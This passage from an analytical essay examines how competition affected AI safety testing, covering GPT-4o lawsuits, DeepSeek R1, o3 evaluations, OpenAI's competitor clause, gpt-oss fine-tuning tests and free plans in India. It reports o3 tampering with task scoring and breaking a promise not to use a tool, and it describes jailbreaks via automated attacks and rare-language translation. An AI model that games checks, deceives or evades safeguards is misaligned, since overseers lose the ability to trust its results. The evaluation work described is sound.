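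The red teamers had a better chance of noticing dependence, since their work covered self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human. OpenAI reported an early sign of it, as some early testers had used language that might show a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company judged these cases apparently benign and said they needed study over longer periods. A few more weeks of testing would probably not have turned this into a reason to delay, because dependence of the kind the families describe took months to develop. Testers with new accounts also see a different product from someone whose personal details have been accumulating in GPT-4o's memory for half a year.

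The Raines' strongest evidence of a flaw that testers could have found comes from two scores OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time when each test was a single question, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions. This inference goes too far, because the red teamers had held longer conversations from their second phase on. But if OpenAI relied on single questions for its scores, it missed a serious weakness.

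Long use would be dangerous even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a person in crisis one harmful reply in every thousand. Someone who exchanges 20 messages with it has about a 2% chance of getting a harmful reply, while someone who exchanges 300 in a day, as the Raines say Adam eventually did, has about a 26% chance that day. Tests that use only short conversations will almost always miss a fault like this.

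Once someone has written a test for longer conversations, it can be run automatically, probably within a week. OpenAI lacked the right test, and a rushed team is less likely to stop and design one. But the scores came out fifteen months after the launch. If OpenAI needed anywhere near that long to run such a test, another month before May 13 would probably not have been enough. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o several times by then, so the 73.5% score may not describe the version it launched.

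Those updates also make it harder to connect the launch to the harm. According to Tech Justice Law's complaint, ChatGPT kept replying to Alice Carrier appropriately throughout 2024, including more than seven months of GPT-4o, "until updates to the product's design pushed Alice down a self-destructing path". The complaint cites changes in November 2024 and in 2025, including an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within about a week because it was too agreeable. If that is right, the version that OpenAI tested in a hurry responded acceptably to her, and the problems began with later updates. Adam Raine died eleven months after the launch, and a Lebanese boy whose family has joined the San Francisco cases died in April 2026, almost two years after it.

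GPT-4o was a hosted model, so OpenAI could have changed it on any day in that time. OpenAI's later decisions about updates, memory and long conversations therefore seem more likely to have contributed to these deaths than the week of testing in May 2024. Rivalry may have influenced those decisions too, since the Raines allege that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking in order to dominate the market, but this is separate from the claim about Google's conference.

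The courts may never have to rule on the launch date. A family suing over a defective product has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was in a hurry. The hurry matters more to the negligence claims, which depend on how carefully OpenAI behaved.

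## DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3 and later open-weight releases

GPT-4o's launch coincided with a single Google event. The next year, OpenAI faced a competitor whose model anyone could run, at a price nobody could easily raise later. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025, under a licence that let people download, modify and sell it. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem in writing before answering, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. By April, people testing OpenAI's models were complaining that they had too little time, and in August OpenAI published model weights of its own.

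### What DeepSeek's release did

DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output. OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview and $10 for GPT-4o, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. DeepSeek said it spent $5.6 million training the base model, excluding earlier research, and $294,000 on the later reasoning stage. Analysts doubted these figures. A widely cited estimate of GPT-4's training cost was $79 million.

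Investors reacted a week later, on January 27, when shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17% over concerns that training good models so cheaply might reduce demand for chips. Demand grew instead, and Nvidia's revenue in the quarter ending in April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026.

OpenAI had no listed shares, so its losses are harder to see. Taboga used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to the model they choose. In the week of R1's release, closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI handled 64% of OpenRouter's traffic. A year later their share was still 62%, and total traffic had grown fourteenfold. By July 2026 their share had fallen to 23%, although they were handling nearly 40 times as much traffic as when R1 came out. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so the wider market has probably shifted less.

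The effect on OpenAI's plans is better documented, because Altman announced it. On the day Nvidia fell, he welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It is unclear which ones he meant. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that it was about two weeks away. He promised it to free users on January 23, three days after R1's release, so DeepSeek may have influenced the decision to offer it for free more than the release date. On January 31 he wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, but that changing this wasn't its highest priority.

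### Was R1 aimed at rivals?

No public document or witness suggests that R1 was a spoiler release. In July 2024, after an earlier DeepSeek model set off a price war in China, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek hadn't meant to start one and had priced the model a little above cost. He also said that publishing models earned respect and attracted good researchers. Founders often describe their motives this way, but Liang did so six months before R1 came out.

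DeepSeek later published figures that support him on price. In March 2025 it said that a day's computing for its hosted models would cost $87,072 at rental prices, and that billing all that use at R1's rates would bring in $562,027. It admitted that real revenue was much lower, partly because its app was free. Even so, the price that shocked the market was probably above the cost of running the model, so it would not meet the first test for predatory pricing. DeepSeek would also have struggled to recoup a loss on R1 by raising the price later, because customers could have moved to another company hosting the same weights.

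The investor Bill Ackman wondered publicly whether DeepSeek's hedge fund had bet that Nvidia's stock would fall. No evidence of this has come out. Such a bet would have given DeepSeek a reason to release R1 other than weakening a rival, because Nvidia sells chips and doesn't compete with DeepSeek.

R1's release date is weak evidence that it was a spoiler. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day, and Chinese New Year was nine days away, which gave both companies an ordinary reason to finish by then. DeepSeek appears to have wanted recognition for making a good, inexpensive model.

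DeepSeek's original paper on R1 gave no results from tests for dangerous abilities. Within two weeks, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had used an automated method for getting around safeguards to try 50 harmful requests on the model, and it complied with all 50. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a revised version of the paper. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek skipped these tests to meet a deadline. It may not have thought they were needed, in which case having more time wouldn't have led it to run them.

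### Kimi K3 and the reaction of investors

Moonshot caused a similar shock on July 16, 2026, with Kimi K3, a much larger model whose weights it planned to publish later. Taboga compared closing share prices on the first and last days of a short period around each reaction.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
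| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The two falls were almost the same size, but they hit different companies. Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap. Moonshot charged half as much per output token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used so many tokens that running a standard set of tests cost only 29% less. Taboga thinks investors had learned of another good supplier at existing prices. That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that also published strong models and had little else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which have other businesses, barely moved. Contracts tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, though these contracts trade on cryptocurrency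 exchanges and their prices may not be reliable.

If Chinese companies publish weights to damage American ones, the share-price falls that followed Kimi K3's release were poorly targeted. But the study can't establish what caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these effects, and warned that the falls can't even be treated as an upper limit on the models' effect.

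Moonshot also did not act like a company engaged in predatory pricing. McGee had pointed out that a company trying to ruin its rivals with low prices must serve the customers those prices attract, but within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing power. It was also reportedly seeking a stock market listing in Hong Kong at a value of about $30 billion, which gave it its own reason to impress investors.

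Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3, and Google also released new models. Some commentators guessed that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no public evidence to confirm it. A reserve would be good for safety because a company that has already tested a model can launch it within days of a rival's without cutting any testing, while a company without a reserve has to hurry.

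*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined a broader sample of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The study measured how yields on long-term US government bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one. Because many of these periods overlapped, Björkegren also ran a regression that estimated the contribution of each day before and after a release, assuming that the effects of different releases add up. The regression showed the same pattern. Neither the model's quality nor whether an open release came from China made a meaningful difference.

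Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to have different economic effects. For instance, open models might spread the gains more widely or lead more companies to borrow for their own computing. A causal reading also requires that release dates are unrelated to other events that move bond yields. Björkegren found hints that shares in American AI companies did worse around open releases. That would be more relevant to spoilers, but the results were too noisy to rely on.

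### How long did testers have with o3?

OpenAI launched its next large reasoning model, o3, on April 16, 2025, together with the smaller o4-mini. Five days earlier, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) had reported that the company was rushing its tests. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. One person familiar with that work said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Someone involved in testing o3 called the new approach "a recipe for disaster".

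These are anonymous insiders, who belong in the second grade of evidence, but eight is a large number. Besides the lack of time, they complained about how OpenAI tested for misuse. The company had said it would train special versions of its models for misuse, such as making biological weapons, to find out how dangerous the models could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, weaker models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the version the public would get.

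OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation saves the most time on questions that testers already know how to ask, but the GPT-4 example concerns dangers that took people two months to find.

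The chemical engineer Andrew White, one of GPT-4's outside testers, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The model then used tools for reading papers and searching a directory of manufacturers to find somewhere to have the compound made, the Financial Times (2023) reported. Now that White has devised this experiment, a tester could repeat it on a new model in an afternoon. A short testing window is therefore more dangerous when a model can do something new than when testers are checking for known risks, and o3 was much better than earlier models at using tools.

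OpenAI and METR both reported more testing time for o3 than the "just days" in the newspaper's account, though far less than six months. OpenAI said in its system card that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days", and METR said it had received access three weeks before the release. The two figures may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

METR found that o3 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, succeeding half the time. It also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, where o3 was supposed to make a program run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, sometimes by interfering with the clock. Testers can find such behaviour quickly because they can run a test many times. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give testers a 95% chance of catching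 it at least once.

Other problems take more time to find. METR said it had tested o3 in a "relatively short time" with only simple tools around the model, and expected more effort to draw out better performance, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but said such behaviour wouldn't necessarily show in the model's outputs. METR had also tested earlier checkpoints, though OpenAI said it gave outside assessors the final candidates too.

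Besides METR, Apollo Research tested o3 for deception and found that it would use a certain tool after promising not to. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave the model 36 hacking challenges, and it solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the hard ones. The American and British government institutes also had early versions. None of the private groups thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe.

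The newspaper's comparison is also a little unfair to OpenAI. GPT-4's six months covered much of its development, and testers looked at several versions. OpenAI had shown an early version of o3 on December 20, 2024, and had invited safety researchers to apply for access. Counted from that date, o3 had 117 days, or nearly four months, before its launch. But the o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different version, so testers could learn only part of what they needed from the early access. Testers of the later version probably did have only days or weeks, as the newspaper's sources said.

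It is doubtful that DeepSeek caused the hurry. TechBriefly linked the shorter tests to competition from DeepSeek's open models, while The Decoder and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* named Meta, Google and xAI. In February, Altman had said that OpenAI would build o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. He changed the plan on April 4, explaining that GPT-5 was harder to put together than expected and could be made much better with more time. Pressure from rivals may still have made OpenAI want something to offer in the meantime, but his explanation suggests that o3's release date depended at least as much on OpenAI's own delays as on any other company's launch.

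### If a rival is careless

The day before it launched o3, OpenAI replaced the safety framework it had used for GPT-4o. The new version says that testing methods must suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", with automated tests for every covered model and occasional deeper investigations. It mentions fine-tuning (training a model further, in this case for misuse) as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI had promised such tests much more broadly in the first version, so lowering the requirement removed one of the testers' grounds for complaint. OpenAI also removed persuasion, the only risk on which GPT-4o had scored above low, from the list of tracked risks.

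The most controversial change was a section on how OpenAI would respond to a less careful competitor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. In biology and chemistry, for example, a High model is one that gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. But if another developer releases a High model, or one at the more dangerous "Critical" level, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and have information to prove that they are.

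The argument for the clause is about marginal risk. Suppose a rival's unprotected model could help 100 would-be attackers, and an equally unprotected model from OpenAI would help only five more. Strict safeguards at OpenAI would then stop only those five, while making its model less useful to biologists. A company that says openly that it may relax its rules is also better than one that relaxes them quietly.

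However, the numbers are hard to know in practice, and OpenAI's leaders have the final say on them, with oversight from a board committee. A company that wants to launch may persuade itself that the extra risk is small. The last condition is also weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could in principle drop to 25% and still be more protective, so only the judgement about overall risk would prevent such a cut.

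Open weights make the clause more important. A rival that released a hosted model without safeguards could add them the next week, and OpenAI would lose its reason for relaxing its own. A careless open release can't be fixed this way, so it could justify lower standards indefinitely. A spoiler release could therefore reduce safety at companies that had nothing to do with it, even if they kept testing for just as long. The clause covers safeguards and does not permit skipping tests.

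OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. Another part of the framework includes the "baseline risk" from other companies' models among the factors its Safety Advisory Group should consider when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to make an announcement about that judgement. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause itself.

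Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and attention to newer dangers, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried.

The April 2025 wording may soon change. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to its 2025 announcement, so the clause was evidently still in force then. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU. Its rules for deciding whether a risk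 is acceptable contain no exception for careless rivals, which may limit how far OpenAI could use the clause.

Other developers have similar provisions. Anthropic said in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and separated the measures it would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta built the comparison into its definitions the same month by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable"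 a catastrophe. Under such a test, each company's release of a dangerous model makes the next company's model look less dangerous.

### OpenAI's own open weights

In contrast with o3, OpenAI delayed the launch of gpt-oss for testing despite pressure from rivals. Altman announced the plan for an open model on March 31, 2025, two months after his remark about the wrong side of history. In June he moved the release to later in the summer, saying that researchers had made an unexpected discovery. On July 11 he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, noting that OpenAI couldn't pull the weights back once they were out. The company released two models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on August 5.

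Altman later told CNBC that OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it feared a world built mostly on Chinese open models. The release was at least partly defensive, but it wasn't an obvious spoiler, because OpenAI's best models stayed closed and kept earning money, and developers who started with the free models might later pay for the closed ones. Taboga compares such releases to how software companies in the 1990s learned to give away programs and sell the services around them.

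For the main safety test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve one version at tasks related to making biological threats, and gave it a web browser. They trained another version on hacking competitions. Even after this, the model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. It did slightly better than existing open models at some of the biological tasks, but was not a great advance over them.

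This test accounts for the kind of retraining that outsiders had already done with Llama. It is limited because OpenAI's researchers worked for weeks, while attackers will have years and better methods. The comparison with other open models also follows the reasoning behind the competitor clause, although OpenAI didn't need the clause here because gpt-oss stayed below High.

OpenAI may have wanted the July delay to improve its own model, since Moonshot released the weights of a strong model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay. Only the timing suggests this motive, whereas the misuse tests are documented, though both could have been reasons for the delay.

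Several things made it easier for OpenAI to delay gpt-oss than GPT-4o or o3. It had promised the model for a season, not a date, so a delay of 25 days was only a small embarrassment. The model was going to be free, so OpenAI lost no sales by waiting. And it couldn't have undone the mistake it was trying to avoid. Competition made OpenAI want to release an open model, but not by a particular day.

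### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot dealt with the same problem at an earlier stage, during training. Before launching Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's test scores somewhat. Like Meta's filtering of Muse Spark's training data, this precaution still provides some protection after users have trained away the model's refusals.

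Moonshot accepted lower scores for this precaution in a market where developers advertise them, which is some evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. The commercial loss was probably small, since few customers buy a model to attack computers, although some who defend them will notice the difference. The precaution also has limits, because a model that is good at writing software can probably work out a good deal about attacking it.

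Moonshot published the weights 12 days after the launch, on November 4. The delay gave the company a chance to fix any fault that many users hit immediately, but it was much less likely to reveal what a skilled attacker could get from the model with a month of extra training.

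## Free plans in India and the price cuts of 2026

A free subscription to a hosted model, unlike open weights, costs the developer more as more people use it. In the second half of 2025, Perplexity, Google and OpenAI all gave away subscriptions in India, which has about a billion internet subscribers, very few of whom had ever paid for AI.

### Who gave away what

The first offer came from Perplexity, a start-up that makes an AI search engine. On July 17, 2025, the telecom company Airtel announced that all 360 million of its Indian customers could have Perplexity Pro free for a year (Airtel, 2025). At around the same time, Google gave Indian students its paid Gemini plan, which otherwise cost ₹19,500 a year, according to Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race*. OpenAI followed in August with ChatGPT Go, a plan for India that cost ₹399 a month, or about $4.50, when its cheapest paid plan had until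 then cost $20 a month. Go allowed ten times as many messages, images and file uploads as the ordinary free plan.

Google then made a much broader offer. Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025) announced on October 30 that customers of Jio, Reliance's telecom company, would get Google AI Pro free for 18 months. The offer began with people aged 18 to 25 on 5G plans costing at least ₹349, according to Voice&Data's *Reliance and Google partner to bring free Gemini AI Pro to Jio users* (2025). By December, Reuters' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025) described it as an offer to all 500 million Jio customers. Five days after Reliance's announcement, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year for people in India who registered a payment method, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go now free for one year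 in India* (2025).

| Plan | Free from | Free for | Normal price | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro (Airtel) | July 17, 2025 | 12 months | ₹17,000 a year | July 2026 |
| Google AI Pro (Jio) | October 30, 2025 | 18 months | ₹35,100 for 18 months | End of April 2027 |
| ChatGPT Go | November 4, 2025 | 12 months | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated for Reuters that by mid-December ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India, more than twice as many as in the United States and 607% more than a year earlier. Gemini had 17 million in India, compared with 3 million in the United States. India also accounted for more than a third of Perplexity's daily users worldwide, up from 7% the year before.

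The ChatGPT figure is a poor measure of the free plan's effect, because Go had been free for only about five weeks of that year. Gemini's modest growth is easier to connect with its offer. Its daily users had risen 15% since the Jio launch, an increase of about 2.2 million people, or less than half a percent of Jio's customers. Perplexity, the least known of the three, seems to have gained the most relative to its size.

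### When the free periods ended

Six months into Perplexity's offer, new billing rules required users to register a payment card, which angered people who had signed up for a free year with no such condition (Padmanabhan, 2026, *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file*). By early February 2026, Airtel had closed the offer to new customers and replaced it with a year of Adobe's design software (Rahul M, 2026, *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000*). Customers who had already claimed Perplexity Pro kept it for their full year.

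The first free years of ChatGPT Go ran out in November 2026. The plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered some people who tried to cancel three more months at ₹99 each. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, passed on advice to say in the cancellation survey that the price was too high and that Gemini was the alternative. OpenAI hasn't explained who qualifies, so naming Gemini may make no difference.

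It isn't known how many people stayed and paid. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, said in an interview published on November 3 that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January. But he called turning them into subscribers a challenge and did not say how many were paying, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The first free years had not yet ended when the interview was published. Google's results will take longer, and its offer makes it harder for OpenAI to get users to pay, because a Jio customer who has both plans can drop ChatGPT Go and keep using Gemini free for about six months.

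### What the plans cost

Google gave up far less than the roughly $200 billion that 18 months of Google AI Pro for 500 million people would be worth at list price, since hardly any of them would have bought it. Sensor Tower estimated that Indians spent only $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions between 2023 and mid-2025, Inc42 reported, while Americans spent $330 million. At $20 a month, $8 million is 400,000 monthly payments. The actual expense of the free plans was computing, and none of the three companies has published a figure for it.

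As a guess, suppose that making Go free led OpenAI to spend an extra cent a day on each of its 73 million daily users in India, or about $266 million a year. To recover that, OpenAI would need about five million people, or 7% of those users, to pay the full price for a year, and rather more once the cost of serving them is included. If the extra cost were a tenth of a cent a day, half a million would be enough.

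Opinions differ on whether Indians will pay. Mohammad Faisal, an analyst at the research firm TechArc, told Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push* (2025) that the opportunity would be massive even if only 10% or 20% of Indian internet users eventually subscribed. Ankush Sabharwal, founder of the Indian AI company CoRover.ai, told Inc42 that growing use didn't justify expecting people to pay. Neither comment covers what the telecom companies contribute. If Reliance pays Google for each subscription, Google may be losing little or nothing, but the terms aren't public.

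### Were the plans meant to hurt rivals?

Google's partnership with Jio is the best evidence that the companies were trying to keep users from one another. In mid-2025 Indian media reported that OpenAI and Jio were discussing cheaper ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Suri and Kathuria's *How exclusive partnerships shape the AI landscape and competition*. By the end of October Jio had partnered with Google instead. That looks like preemption, although Google would have wanted access to Jio's customers even if OpenAI had never approached Jio. The five days between Google's offer and OpenAI's are weaker evidence, because that is too little time to organise a national promotion and OpenAI had probably planned its free year already.

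A free plan also doesn't reliably keep users from a rival. Reuters spoke to Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad who used the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day. The only explicitly exclusive offer, Airtel's, excluded customers of other telecom companies but didn't stop Airtel's own customers from using ChatGPT. If Airtel was targeting a rival, it was more likely Jio than OpenAI.

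Predatory pricing by Perplexity also seems unlikely because its Pro plan let users choose models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude. Perplexity presumably had to pay OpenAI and Anthropic for these models, so its rivals got more business as more people used the free plan. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian digital policy publication MediaNama, suggested in an article carried by Scroll.in that Perplexity had a simpler motive, which was to stay "in the game" and make it easier to raise money. Its valuation had gone up since the launch.

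Five analysts told Reuters that the companies wanted data. Indians often mix languages and dialects in one conversation, and existing training data contains little of this. OpenAI tells users of the free plan that it may use their conversations to improve its models unless they opt out, as Hassan had. Singh has said that OpenAI's real focus in India is Hindi and regional languages, as 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*. The data motive fits OpenAI and Perplexity better than Google, which already had plenty of Indian data from search. It also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI gave away Go, because people on the ordinary free plan were already supplying conversations.

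In August 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to adults in India on both the free plan and Go, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026), so it can now earn money from people who never subscribe. Google had other products to sell from the start, because its agreement with Reliance also covered cloud computing and AI for businesses. All three companies could therefore hope to profit from their Indian users even if no rival gave up. On present evidence, the plans were partly defensive attempts to build a customer base, not spoilers. However, no internal documents have become public, and a company's own forecast of how many Indians would pay could change that judgement.

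### The Jio precedent

Indian commentators repeatedly compared the free plans with Jio's own launch in September 2016, when it offered free calls and several months of free mobile data. Airtel complained to the Competition Commission of India that this was predatory. The commission dismissed the complaint in June 2017 because under Indian law only a dominant company can be guilty of predatory pricing, and Jio had less than 7% of the market. It also saw nothing anticompetitive in a new company attracting customers with free offers. The telecom regulator let most of the free period stand, but in April 2017 it told Jio to withdraw its offer of a further three months. Over the next few years several of Jio's competitors merged or went bankrupt, and Jio now has more than 500 million customers.

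The telecom regulator was much stricter about free access to selected websites. It banned Facebook's Free Basics, which offered such access, and objected to a similar Airtel scheme. Suri and Kathuria see Airtel's bundle with Perplexity as similar, and worry that customers will stick with whatever their telecom company gives them. They doubt the bundle will help a small company challenge the big ones, because Perplexity depends on the big companies' models. Their concern is reasonable, but the ban probably doesn't cover the bundle, because it was about the price of data and Airtel gave away a subscription.

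No competition authority, in India or elsewhere, appears to have acted against a free AI plan. If one did, OpenAI and Google would have a weaker defense as newcomers than Jio had. ChatGPT had more than four times as many daily users in India as Gemini, and the commission has already ruled against Google for making manufacturers install its apps on Android televisions.

Jio's free offer is a doubtful guide to whether the free AI plans will make money. When it ended, customers who still wanted mobile data had to buy it, but someone whose free year of ChatGPT Go ends can return to the ordinary free plan or use a rival's. Jio had also already built its network, so each extra phone call cost it very little, which isn't true of each extra chatbot answer.

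### The price contest of 2026

In 2026 price competition spread to companies that build products on AI models and pay for each use. In July Meta and xAI were charging these customers far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly planned to cut its prices if Anthropic did so first. By early November Meta had added a cheap model, Muse Ember. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 36 points for overall ability, against 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder, but Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

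Meta had only recently begun selling access to its models, and its best ones were weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A latecomer with a weaker product normally has to charge less, so Meta's low prices can be explained without assuming it wanted to hurt its rivals. OpenAI's plan, if the reports are right, was defensive. It may have helped keep prices up, because Anthropic would gain little from a cut that OpenAI was sure to match. A plan reported in the press can deter rivals, much as the chain store's reputation for fighting does, even if nobody intended it to.

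Low prices may come from subsidies or from lower costs, and outsiders often can't tell which. Most of the price difference between Muse Ember and Muse Wonder probably comes from lower costs. If Ember were as expensive to run as Wonder, Meta would be paying about 98% of the cost of every task itself, assuming it sells Wonder at roughly cost. A much likelier explanation is that Ember is a smaller model that needs less computing, and customers accept a lower score in exchange for the lower price. But Meta could still be charging only half of what Ember costs to run, because even then the price would look like the result of good engineering.

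Open-weight models allow a better check because many companies can host the same weights. A host with no other business has to charge enough to cover its computing costs, unless its investors are covering the loss. If several such hosts charge about the same as the developer, the developer's price is probably not below its running costs. This check doesn't work for Ember, because only Meta can run it. Prices per token can also mislead when a model uses a lot of tokens, as Kimi K3 did. A discount with an end date is easier to interpret. Google's Gemini 4 prices were due to double on December 1, an increase that a change in Google's costs would not explain.

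### More users, same tests

ChatGPT Go included GPT-5, which had been out for three months when the free year in India began, so the promotion didn't create a deadline for testing it. Price cuts don't normally create testing deadlines either.

However, more people were exposed to any undetected fault. Sensor Tower's figures imply that ChatGPT had about 10 million daily users in India in December 2024. A fault that gave one user in a million a dangerous answer each day would have affected about 10 people a day then and 73 a day a year later. OpenAI might also find the fault sooner because more people could report it. The change matters less for rare catastrophic misuse, since someone planning an attack could already have used the ordinary free plan or paid $4.50. The extra exposure is mainly to everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or emotional dependence.

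Go also lets people use ChatGPT for longer. Hassan told Reuters that he used to run into the limits of the ordinary free plan, and OpenAI says Go includes unlimited everyday text chats. The company has admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and message limits keep some conversations short, even though OpenAI did not design them as a safeguard. Go also has a longer memory. A person in crisis who gets the plan free may therefore be using ChatGPT under conditions that testers find hard to reproduce.

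Monitoring has to grow with use. If an automated system sends one conversation in 10,000 to a human reviewer, and each daily user has one conversation, growth from 10 million to 73 million users raises the number of cases for review from 1,000 to 7,300 a day. In India, reviewers also need to read many languages, often mixed together. If the analysts are right that training data contains little of this mixed speech, the model's refusals and the filters around it may also be less reliable for it. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into rarely used languages such as Zulu, though the method worked much less often with widely used languages. None of the three companies appears to have published safety results for mixed Indian languages in connection with its offer, or figures on harmful conversations by country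 or plan.

Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the consultancy AI & Beyond, warned in Inc42 that cheap models would increase fraud and misinformation in a country where digital literacy is uneven. Beerud Sheth, the founder of the messaging company Gupshup, replied that people who know how AI works are harder to fool. Both effects are plausible, and they may come at different times, since a fraudster can start using a new tool in a day while the public takes much longer to learn what it can do. Low prices for business customers help fraudsters more directly. At a fiftieth of the price per task, a fraudster can make fifty times as many attempts on the same budget, and a weaker model is good enough for a scam that needs only one success in a thousand attempts.

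## Launches timed against rivals, December 2025 and February 2026

A launch planned around a rival's announcement usually gives testers a deadline, which free plans and price cuts seldom do. OpenAI reportedly brought GPT-5.2 forward in December 2025 because of competition from Google, and in February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models within minutes of each other. Both companies published system cards for these models, so outsiders can compare claims that the companies were racing with what the developers tested.

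### The "code red" memo

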